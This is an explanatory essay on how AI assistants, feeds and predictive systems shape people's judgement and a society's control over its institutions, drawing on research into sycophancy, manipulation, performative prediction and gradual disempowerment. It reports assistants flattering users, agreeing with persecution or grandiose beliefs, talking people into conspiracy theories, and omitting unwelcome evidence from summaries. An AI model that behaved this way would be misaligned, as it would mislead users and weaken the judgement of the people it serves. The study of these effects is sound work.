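In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues tested how flattery affects people's judgement. Participants considered a conflict with another person and received responses from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. They also rated its responses higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

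The sycophantic responses mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrowed people's attention to their own side of the story, though they call this part of the analysis exploratory. They found that the effects were not confined to vulnerable or technologically naive people.

The study measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they later apologised. Being less willing to make peace can be reasonable, because the other person is sometimes to blame. But a flattering assistant takes the user's side whoever is at fault, so even though its support feels like a second opinion, the user can't learn from it who is to blame.

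### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

Experiments can't show how often assistants influence people's opinions and judgement in everyday use. Researchers need real conversations to measure that, most of which belong to the companies that run the assistants. For *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with its own assistant, Claude, using a method designed to protect users' privacy.

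The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning roughly that a conversation could weaken a person's control over their own beliefs, judgements or actions. When some users said they were being persecuted or had a grand destiny, Claude emphatically agreed. It gave others definitive moral verdicts on people, based only on the user's account. It also wrote complete personal messages on matters involving users' values, and users appeared to send them word for word.

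Severe cases of disempowerment potential occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were substantially more common in those about personal matters such as relationships and lifestyle. Disempowerment potential became more common over time, and users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of it. This fits the experiments on sycophancy and suggests that a developer who trains on such ratings without correcting for this preference could make the problem worse.

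Even a rate below one in a thousand can mean many severe conversations, because people use assistants so much. If people had 100 million conversations with assistants in a week and one in 2,000 were severe, that would be 50,000 severe conversations. However, the researchers measured only potential. They read what people and Claude wrote, but could not find out whether anyone came to believe something false or regretted a message. A person who asks for a complete draft, for example, may know exactly what she wants to say and just hate writing.

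Anthropic was also studying its own product and has an interest in a low number. Outsiders can't repeat the count without access to the conversations. The findings about approval ratings and the rising trend don't flatter the company, which makes the study somewhat more believable, but an independent check would be better evidence. The results may not apply to other assistants, whose users and training differ.

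### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Assistants can also correct mistaken beliefs by answering each person's objections. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later.

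So someone who had been 80 per cent sure would drop to about 64 per cent. Most participants still believed the theory afterwards (Science News, *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*). The psychologist Robbie Sutton, who considers the study an important step forward, told the magazine that the needs that draw people to conspiracy theories remain.

*Science* issued an expression of concern about the study in 2026. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan reports that the researchers had screened participants differently from how the paper described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers say that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published corrected data covering 2,094 participants,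 and in their summary they still report a reduction of about 20 per cent.

Other experiments make it unlikely that these errors produced the finding. Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the finding twice (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). In *Just the facts*, the effect persisted through most of the changes researchers made to the conversations. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* found the same effect for beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice. Several of the original researchers also worked on that study, so Nyhan's results are more independent evidence.

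Well-known conspiracy theories are in one respect easy to rebut, because many people have already written rebuttals. A later study examined theories about two events that had just happened: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that conversations of about seven minutes lowered belief by around 7 points out of 100 among 1,514 believers. A sheet of 15 facts with sources had only a fifth to a seventh as much effect on people's own theories.

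With few facts available, the assistant mostly urged people not to jump to conclusions. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, which covers the first attempt on Trump's life, attributes the effect to this caution as well as to factual rebuttals. After a second attempt two months later, people who had talked with the assistant were about half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about it. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive.

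It seems to matter little that the arguments come from a machine. The title of *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* states its main result. But people are harder to persuade when they think the machine is politically biased against them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling them first that the model was biased against their party weakened the correction by 28 per cent, so most of the effect remained. A politician who attacks an assistant as partisan could make it less useful for correcting his supporters, whether or not the accusation is true.

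These conversations also show that an assistant can persuade people while staying accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the claims checked in the 2024 study as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, although that figure predates the correction. But the same technique can also persuade people of false conclusions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Costello and others in which language models talked people into believing conspiracy theories. Whether an assistant weakens or strengthens false beliefs depends on how people have trained and instructed it.

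### From paid participants to ordinary users

In nearly all of these experiments, participants were paid for their attention. The policy conversations in the 2026 study had a median length of 14 minutes. Few people would discuss pension rules or planning law for that long without being paid, and those who would are probably unusual. Both large persuasion studies include this caveat. Their results are best read as the effects on voters who are giving their full attention, which campaigns have always found hard to get.

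Debunking assistants have the same problem, but worse, because the people who most need to talk to one have the least reason to open it. The researchers regard getting these people to take part as the main difficulty.

People already use writing assistants at work and ask chatbots about their relationships because they want help, so autocomplete and flattery can influence them without a campaign having to recruit them. The experiments on these two routes are smaller and measure only what people say soon afterwards, but we may learn more about ordinary life from them than from the contests with champion debaters.

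Ordinary use also differs from experiments in ways that could strengthen an assistant's influence. Participants talk to the model once or a few times, while regular users may consult the same assistant daily for years and come to accept its answers with little checking, as people did in the experiments on cognitive surrender. But regular users also have friends, newspapers and their own experience, any of which can contradict the assistant.

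A better test would randomly give some regular users a less agreeable version of their assistant for several months, then compare their beliefs and relationships with everyone else's. Only the companies can run such an experiment on their own products, as Meta did with its feeds in 2020.

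## When influence undermines a person's own judgement

People influence each other whenever they talk, so influence alone can't be what is wrong with feeds and assistants. The size of the effect doesn't determine whether influence is wrong either. A doctor who completely changes a patient's mind by showing her an X-ray has done nothing wrong, but an advertiser who preys on a teenager's insecurity has, even if the teenager buys nothing.

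### Persuasion, coercion, nudges and manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, start from the idea that we can influence a person's decision by changing her options or by changing how she understands them. In their example, a car dealership manager wants her sales staff to work late in summer. If she points out that customers shop later on long evenings, or offers overtime pay, she is using rational persuasion, because her staff can weigh and reject these reasons. If she threatens to fire anyone who refuses, she is coercing them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option. If she has no authority to fire anyone, the threat is deceptive and she is manipulating them.

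People who give in to coercion know exactly why they did. Manipulation interferes with how a person makes up her mind, so afterwards she may not fully understand why she acted.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in 2008. A nudge presents options in a way that predictably changes what people choose, without removing any option or significantly changing what it costs. A cafeteria manager nudges customers by putting fruit in front of the chocolate cake, and a surgeon nudges patients by saying that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate rather than a 10 per cent death rate.

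Some influence on people's choices is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse manipulating them. Defenders of nudges point out that some food has to go at the front of a cafeteria counter. A feed also has to put some post first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers with the case of a man on a packed subway train who is bound to bump into people, and who uses this as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

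### Hypernudges

The legal scholar Karen Yeung thinks software has made nudges far more powerful. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle in the same way, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, works out a new one from her position and live traffic data.

A hypernudge is a personalised nudge that software keeps adjusting in response to what the person does and to patterns across the whole population. The company behind it collects the data and can reuse it elsewhere. Facebook can nudge millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump affects only one or two cars at a time.

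Google Maps is a mild example of a hypernudge, because the driver chose the destination. Uber has used similar methods on its drivers. When a driver tried to log off, the app might display a message that she was only $10 away from making $330. The target was arbitrary, but people dislike stopping just short of a goal, and Uber benefits from having more cars on the road. Both apps use personal data to make suggestions that the driver can refuse, so the term "hypernudge" describes how an influence works without establishing that it is wrong.

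Yeung argues that notifying people and getting their consent isn't enough to make hypernudges legitimate. This seems right, since a driver who accepted Uber's terms when she signed up could hardly have considered a message that software would write for her two years later.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decision-making. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and software lets them find each person's weaknesses, but hidden influence is manipulation even if it exploits no weakness.

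Susser and colleagues illustrate this with a martini lover who shouldn't drink. In one version, her friends parade martinis in front of her. She knows what they are doing, so if she gives in, the decision is still hers. In another, her friends secretly arrange for her to come across articles about alcohol and weight gain, and she stays sober. Susser and colleagues say only the second group manipulated her, even though she agrees she made the better choice.

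Their clearest real case is a Facebook strategy document that an Australian newspaper obtained in 2017. According to the newspaper, the document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as fourteen at moments when they felt insecure or worthless. Facebook called the report misleading and said it had not built these features to target advertisements.

Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people can guess roughly why the warnings are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers. By this test, an ordinary feed is a borderline case. Most users probably realise the company wants them to keep scrolling, but some may assume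 the first article is the most important news of the day.

Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are a bigger problem for the definition. People generally notice these tactics and still call them manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Susser and colleagues answer that anyone who could have resisted was merely persuaded by bad reasons, and that anyone who couldn't was coerced. This seems forced. A son who visits because his mother keeps sighing about her loneliness has other acceptable options, so she hasn't coerced him. But saying she merely persuaded him leaves out that she made him feel guiltier than he had reason to, which is what he resents.

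Knowing about an influence may not be enough to resist it. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues that people may become attached to a social robot even when they know what it is, just as they become attached to film characters they know don't exist. The biased writing assistants changed people's opinions even when researchers had warned them.

Another approach treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that leaves someone with a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or misplaced attention. This explains the guilt trip and the sycophantic assistant, whose praise is open but makes the user overconfident. It explains nagging less well, because a nagged parent may understand the situation perfectly and just want some peace. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition, and some say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure.

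Susser and colleagues also require that someone intend to hide the influence. This would excuse a feed that exploits people's anger if its engineers only wanted more replies. The excuse is reasonable at first, but much weaker once the company knows what its ranking does and keeps using it.

### Endorsement and history

Manipulation can cost people money, but in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) think the deeper harm is to autonomy. Autonomy means governing one's life by beliefs and values that are one's own. A belief can be one's own even if other people helped form it, since everyone gets beliefs from parents, teachers and newspapers.

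Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that a desire is truly a person's own if, on reflection, she wants it to move her to act. By this test, an addict's desire for a drug is his own if he is glad to have it, but not if he takes the drug while wishing he didn't want it. Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of one's deeper values. He added that other people must not have manipulated the reflection itself.

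John Christman thought such accounts paid too little attention to how people acquire their values. In his 1991 account, a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to that process. Her reflection must also be reasonably rational and free of anything that prevents her from examining herself.

Suppose a nurse with few political opinions joins a platform that ranks posts by how likely she is to reply. After she argues with someone about crime, the platform shows her more posts about it, and she begins to follow the activists who write them. Three years later she is convinced that her country should admit far fewer immigrants. She votes accordingly and is proud of her views.

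On Frankfurt's account, these convictions are her own. An advantage of this view is that her opponents can't dismiss her opinions as the algorithm's. But the feed may also have shaped the standards by which she judges herself. If it has led her to see moderates as cowards, she will approve of her own refusal to compromise. Dworkin's extra condition could rule this out, but applying it requires knowing which influences count as manipulation, and philosophers disagree about that.

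On Christman's account, she would have to look at how she came to hold these views. Suppose she learns the software chose posts because they would provoke her, and rarely showed her evidence on the other side. If she says she would never have agreed to form her opinions this way, her views aren't fully autonomous, however strongly she holds them. But if she understands all this and is still glad the software led her to people she thinks are right, her views may well be fully autonomous.

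The difficulty is that the feed has helped form the person who now answers. Many people would also be uneasy to learn how much their religion or politics depended on where they grew up. Still, Christman's account seems better here because it gives the nurse something definite to investigate. She can't learn from it whether her convictions are correct. For that, she would have to read the best arguments against them, and a feed that ranks posts by predicted replies isn't especially likely to show her those.

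### Value capture

A person's values can also change because of a number they can plainly see. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends. She had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners, but her friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step goal.

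The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it value capture when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets the simplified version take over. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he gives the example of people who join a social media platform to connect with others and then become obsessed.

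Suppose a potter posts photographs of her bowls because she wants to meet other potters. The platform shows her a follower count, which rises when she posts videos of bowls smashing. A year later she makes bowls to smash them, and feels that a week without new followers was a bad one. The news app's owners gave their software a proxy for what readers value, whereas the potter has adopted a proxy, her follower count, as her own goal.

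Nguyen thinks people are vulnerable to this because clear numbers have an advantage both in private reasoning and when people justify themselves to others. The potter can tell her family that she has 40,000 followers more easily than she can explain what was good about a conversation on glazes. In his view, she has outsourced part of her autonomy, the continuing work of deciding exactly what she cares about. She takes her values "off the rack" instead of adjusting them to her own experience. According to an abstract on Ohio State University's *Department Colloquium Professor C. Thi Nguyen*, institutions usually design such metrics for their own purposes.

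Numbers can also help people do what they already value. Someone recovering from surgery may need a step count to get her out of the house. She probably avoids value capture if she would ignore the count when it stopped serving her purpose, for instance on the night of the opera. John and Shelley may have decided that fitness mattered more to them than music. Nguyen only guesses that they never consciously made that choice, and a few anecdotes can't establish how common value capture is.

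### Whose preferences count when preferences change

If a system changes what a person wants, its designers can't judge it simply by whether she gets what she wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* using a character called Bob. A recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The value he places on this content would then rise from −100 to 100.

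Suppose the system picks ten videos for Bob, who values ordinary videos at 0 whether or not he has been converted. The totals depend on which Bob does the valuing:

| Preferences used | Ten ordinary videos | Ten conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 0 | −1,000 |
| Bob's preferences at each moment | 0 | 800 |
| Bob's preferences at the end | 0 | 1,000 |

The middle row includes one video at −100 and nine at 100. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to this standard. Such a system would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist because doing so increases engagement over time, even if nobody at the company wanted that. Training assistants on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to the last row, which rewards whatever leaves the person satisfied, including flattery.

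Bob's original preferences may not be the right standard. The same numbers fit a shy man who dreads joining a choir but loves it after the first rehearsal, and most people would say that the friend who talked him into going did him a favour. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story behind Bob's numbers, and conclude that the numbers alone may not be enough to determine the right standard.

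Following a person's original preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate being one. A system that followed his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. And if Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when engineers recorded his preferences, the system would work to keep him one.

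Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including the three in the table. One is to consider only the person's next response. This would protect Bob, because his first conspiracy video is worth −100. But it favours clickbait, which gets the next click but reduces the user's trust. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly for this reason.

Designers could instead use the preferences a person would have developed without the system, or forbid the system to change her preferences at all. Either approach would rule out much of the good that a tutor or a therapy chatbot could do. Designers could also treat one set of preferences as correct, such as those she would have if she were better informed, but then somebody has to choose that set for her.

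The last standard, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows a system to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as that of doing nothing. Converting Bob fails this test because his original self loses 1,000. This is the most principled safeguard of the eight, but it often permits only inaction, and it would also have kept the shy man out of the choir.

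Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express how someone feels about the change itself, which is the focus of Christman's account. The shy man knew what his friend was trying to do and could have left after the first rehearsal. If Bob didn't know that the videos were changing him, he had no comparable chance to resist. This difference seems to matter more than which of their preferences the system satisfied, although Bob might judge this differently before and after his conversion.

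A single video converts Bob, but experiments on real feeds have found small effects or none. His case therefore shows what behaviour an objective would reward, not what current systems can do. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### The ban in Article 5

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To show that a system falls under the main ban on manipulation, a regulator has to establish four things:

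- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. A regulator must again show that the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

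The Act is broader than Susser and colleagues' definition in two respects. Its explanatory recitals cover techniques that people know about but can't control or resist, so the influence need not be hidden. Under the recitals, a company also need not have intended the harm.

An AI system that advertised diet pills to fourteen-year-olds when they felt worthless would probably fall under the ban on exploiting vulnerability. Uber's message to tired drivers is much less likely to, since an extra half-hour of driving is rarely a significant harm. The potter's follower count would almost certainly not be banned, because a counter is not an AI system and conceals nothing. If a writing assistant slightly shifts someone's opinion of the death penalty, a regulator would struggle to identify a resulting decision or harm.

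Bob's case would depend on whether believing conspiracy theories had harmed him, which he would deny. The nurse's case would be harder still, because nobody set out to manipulate her, she made no single decision that a regulator could trace to the feed, and she doesn't think she has been harmed. The Act also covers harm to groups, but a regulator would have to show that a feed which slightly shifted the votes of millions of people had significantly harmed them, and those people would disagree about whether it had.

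## What it means for a society to remain in control

A society can lose control of a system even if each person loses very little. A feed that slightly influences how millions of people vote may barely affect any one voter's autonomy and still change who governs. A society can also control a system that individuals have no control over. A driver has no say over a red light, but her town controls the traffic lights if its council can tell the engineers to put pedestrians first.

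A public has collective control over a system that governs it when it can do four things:

1. set the system's aims
2. understand the system well enough to judge it
3. contest the system's decisions
4. reverse its reliance on the system.

A town stays in control of its traffic lights as long as it can actually change them, even if it doesn't argue about them every year. Engin and colleagues point out that a regulator can order a company to be transparent and still have no way of telling whether it has complied. A government may also have full legal authority over software that runs on infrastructure it doesn't control. They think this problem is worst in poorer countries, because the companies have far more lawyers and engineers than the regulators do.

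These conditions describe what a public is able to do. Legitimacy is a separate requirement, and Engin and colleagues think good government needs both.

### Central banks and markets

Societies delegated important decisions to systems they only partly understood, such as central banks and markets, long before they had computers. These systems are a useful test of the definition, which would be too strict if it implied that every country with a central bank had lost control of its economy.

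Elected politicians usually set a central bank's aims. New Zealand's parliament, for example, added employment to its central bank's goals in 2018 and removed it in 2023. Most voters couldn't explain how the bank chooses an interest rate, but economists outside the bank can criticise its forecasts, and anyone can see whether prices are rising. The second condition can therefore be met without every citizen understanding a system, as long as enough independent people do and everyone else can check its results.

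A homeowner can't appeal against a rise in interest rates, which seems acceptable because the rise doesn't single her out and she can oppose the policy in public and at elections. But a claimant who loses her benefits needs a way to contest her own case. Some arrangements are also easier to reverse than others. New Zealand's parliament can change the central bank's goals with an ordinary law, whereas the European Central Bank's main goal is set in a treaty that every EU member would have to agree to change.

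Markets are a harder case because nobody sets their aims. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that markets have no built-in ethical limits and have supported many trades that people now find repugnant. But people steer markets all the time by what they buy, where they agree to work, and whom they boycott. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. Legislatures can also ban or tax a trade.

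Shoppers don't know everything that determines the price of coffee, but they can tell whether the coffee is worth it to them. A government can take a single good out of the market, as many did with wartime rationing, but no modern country could quickly stop relying on markets altogether. By these conditions, societies have fairly good control over particular markets and much less over markets as a whole, which seems about right. The example also shows that people's influence over markets depends on having money to spend and labour to sell.

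A large platform's recommender system does worse than a central bank on most of these conditions. The company sets the objective, few outsiders can study the results without its help, and users who dislike the ranking can do little except turn off profiling or leave.

### Nowotny's paradox

A society can lose control by relying on predictions that make themselves true. The sociologist Robert Merton described such self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. In his example, which Jedlička (2026) retells in *Why do we need social singularity?*, customers wrongly believe that a bank is about to go bankrupt, so they all withdraw their money, and the bank goes bankrupt.

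Helga Nowotny's *In AI We Trust* (2021) argues that predictive algorithms create a paradox. People use them to gain more control over the future, but the algorithms also lead people to act as predicted, which reduces their agency. Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council, blames this loss of agency on people crediting algorithms with knowledge they don't have. Someone who learns that software has rated her at high risk of a disease may forget that this is only a probability and start living as if she were bound to get it.

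Older statistics mostly described groups. In *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*, Nowotny compares newer systems to an oracle because they give individuals predictions about their own futures. She thinks this makes it easier to forget that the predictions come from past data and that the future is still open.

But the woman could also respond by giving up smoking, and so never get the disease. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on such effects, notes that a prediction can make itself false as well as true. A warning that leads someone to avoid the danger increases her control over the future. The paradox Nowotny describes therefore applies only to some predictions, and Nowotny values forecasts that help people prepare for pandemics.

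Her explanation also leaves out cases in which the person knows nothing about the prediction. If a lender's software rates a borrower as risky and the lender charges more interest, the extra cost may cause the borrower to default, even if the borrower has never heard of the prediction.

### A model that helps to produce its own data

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the mathematics of such cases. Machine learning theory usually assumes that the choice of model doesn't change the world being predicted. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model. Engineers who overlook this effect see the data keep drifting away from their predictions and respond by retraining the model. Each new model then learns from data that the previous one helped to produce.

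Suppose that 5 per cent of a bank's borrowers would default on its cheapest loans. The bank charges more when its software predicts more defaults, and the higher rates add half a percentage point to actual defaults for each point predicted. The software starts by predicting 5 per cent. The bank raises its rates to match, and 7.5 per cent default. After retraining, the software predicts 7.5 per cent, rates go up again, and 8.75 per cent default. The predictions keep rising by smaller and smaller steps until they settle at 10 per cent, where they match the actual default rate.

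Perdomo and colleagues call a model like this *performatively stable*, meaning no other model would fit the data it produces any better. They proved that retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, including that the data don't react too strongly to the model. If each point of predicted risk caused more than one extra point of defaults, the bank's predictions would keep climbing until almost everyone defaulted.

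At 10 per cent the software is right on average, but half of the defaults happen only because it predicted them. An auditor who compared its predictions with the bank's records would find nothing wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that software can shape outcomes and still make predictions that practical statistical tests can't distinguish from the truth. It also examines whether such predictions are worth having.

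A stable model may not be the most accurate one. Researchers call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest average error when they test each model on the data it would produce. If the bank's software predicted that nobody would default, the bank would offer everyone its cheapest loans and 5 per cent would default. Counting each default as 1 and each repayment as 0, the average squared error would be 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the stable prediction of 10 per cent. Retraining would never produce this more accurate model, because the default rate in each round's data is above zero.

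Even the most accurate model may lead to bad outcomes. If the bank set terms so harsh that every borrower was certain to default, a predicted default rate of 100 per cent would be perfectly accurate. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) makes the general point that builders who optimise only for accuracy take no account of whether the outcomes their model brings about are good. Somebody has to decide separately which outcomes the system should be built to produce, which is why setting the aims comes first among the four conditions.

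*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a later survey of the field, discusses *performative power*, which is roughly how far a firm can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. It suggests that competition authorities could use the idea in investigations. A small news site can increase its clicks only by learning what its readers like, but a dominant platform may be able to change what its users like, as the imaginary recommender system did to Bob. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that firms with a lot of performative power can steer whole populations towards whatever is most profitable.

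### Two districts with equal crime

Imagine a city with two districts that have the same amount of crime. The police have recorded 60 incidents in the northern district and 40 in the southern one, perhaps because they have long patrolled the northern one more. The city buys software that sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime. Patrols record 20 incidents a month wherever they go, and the police learn about crime only from patrols.

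After one month, the records show 80 incidents in the north and 40 in the south. After ten months they show 260 and 40, so the north's share has risen from 60 per cent at the start to 87 per cent. Each month the software correctly predicts that all newly recorded incidents will be in the north. It is predicting where the police will record crime, so its accuracy is not evidence of where crime happens.

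*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a gentler rule, in which an officer visits each district with a probability equal to its share of the records. It models this as drawing balls from an urn that starts with 60 red balls for the north and 40 black ones for the other district. The officer draws a ball at random to decide where to go, and each crime she finds adds another ball of that colour. If the two districts have equal crime, the north's share of the balls eventually settles at a random level whose likely range depends on the starting numbers. Here it would usually settle between 50 and 70 per cent, and collecting more data wouldn't correct the original imbalance.

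A small real difference in crime makes this rule much worse, because the district with slightly less crime ends up with no patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that if an officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime on each visit to one district and an 11 per cent chance in the other, she will eventually spend all her time in the second.

Police also learn about crime from residents who call them. Ensign and colleagues find that this weakens the feedback loop without removing it. In the example with 10 and 11 per cent, the district with less crime should get 47.6 per cent of the visits. If residents' reports make up a tenth of the weight in the records and officers' discoveries the rest, their formula gives that district 37.6 per cent. If the two count equally, it gets 46.4 per cent. But the formula assumes that residents of both districts are equally willing to call the police. That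 may not be true if one district has had far more patrols.

The best-known study of real records is also a simulation. As Ensign and colleagues report, Kristian Lum and William Isaac used police data from Oakland, California, to test what would happen if the city used the PredPol program to find drug crime. They compared its predictions with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health data. The program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from that estimate. The simulation shows that the software can create such a loop from real records, but not how often it has done so in a working police department.

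The city in the example could fix the problem by sending some patrols to districts chosen at random. They would find as much crime in the south as in the north, and the police would learn that their records were misleading. Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the data before the software uses them, by giving less weight to crimes found in places that police visit often. This would not work if all patrols went north, because the police would have no data from the south to correct. To keep control of such a system, a public has to be willing to collect evidence that the system would not recommend collecting.

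### Gradual disempowerment

A society can also lose control by becoming dependent, without ever deciding to give up power. Kulveit and colleagues developed the best-known version of this argument. It doesn't require a sudden leap in what AI can do, or AI systems that try to seize power. In outline, it has five premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
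2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation.
3. AI that can replace people weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.

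Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the power to direct their own societies and, in the worst case, might be unable to get basic necessities.

The second premise is the most original. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights, even if its leaders don't care about the public. Dictators also depend on people, because police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies with today's "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. If AI also did the work of the police and the army, a government could ignore protests more safely.

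This outcome could come about without anyone wanting it. Companies would hand decisions to AI under the competitive pressure that Dean Ball described in the dispute of November 2026. Young people may stop training for work that they expect AI to take over, which would make employers more dependent on AI. Everyone might be richer for a while, but people would make a shrinking share of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this stage *relative disempowerment*.

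Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one part of society to keep another in check only moves the problem. If AI took most jobs, for instance, the state could tax the AI companies and give everyone an income. But citizens who used to support the state through their taxes would then depend on it for money, so the state would have more power over them and less need for them. Companies can also use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

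A second objection is that people have adapted to every earlier technology and mostly become better off. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. If AI can do nearly any mental work, people may have no comparable work to move on to. This reply depends on AI progressing that far, which Kulveit and colleagues assume rather than prove.

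Jedlička makes a deeper criticism, that the argument treats technology as a force that drives society in one direction while people hardly resist. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that worsens the loss of influence, and leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He also expects that people's fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

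This criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and propose taxes on AI revenue, rules requiring human oversight, and faster and more representative democratic procedures. They argue that these measures would be costly and that countries adopting them might fall behind those that didn't. But Jedlička is right that they don't explain when resistance succeeds. Legislatures have already pushed back. In 2026, California passed a law against firing people based solely on software output, even though such firings would presumably save employers money.

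The second premise also seems too strong in places. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work and rarely serve as soldiers, yet governments in most democracies treat them rather well because they vote. These examples suggest that political institutions can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. A defender could answer that such institutions have always operated in countries that still needed most adults for something. Nobody knows how long the institutions would last if that changed, and it would be hard to test this safely.

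Kulveit and colleagues present the outcome they describe as a substantial risk, not a forecast, and admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. Their argument is most convincing as a reason to doubt that voting rights alone will be enough to keep a society in control. It doesn't show that people will fail to use those rights while they still have other kinds of influence.

### Deciding from what a system has filtered

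Leaders can keep all their formal powers and still lose control if someone else decides what they see. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) illustrates this with the history of imperial China. In 1380, the first Ming emperor abolished the office of prime minister so that he could rule alone. This left emperors with far more documents than one man could read, so secretaries began attaching a slip to each one with a suggested reply. Only the emperor could approve a reply, in red ink. But approving a draft took a stroke of the brush, while rejecting it meant working through the whole matter himself, so in practice the secretaries' drafts became decisions.

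Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs gained power by controlling the order in which reports reached the emperor, without having to forge any. If he read about a famine only after approving a military campaign, the famine played no part in his decision.

Niu argues that AI systems can now be in the same position. Suppose a minister asks an assistant whether a welfare scheme is working. The assistant searches 400 documents, picks the ten that most closely match her question, and writes a fluent summary that recommends extending the scheme. She can reject the recommendation, but she doesn't know what was in the other 390 documents. An assistant that tends to flatter might also leave out the evidence she would least like to see.

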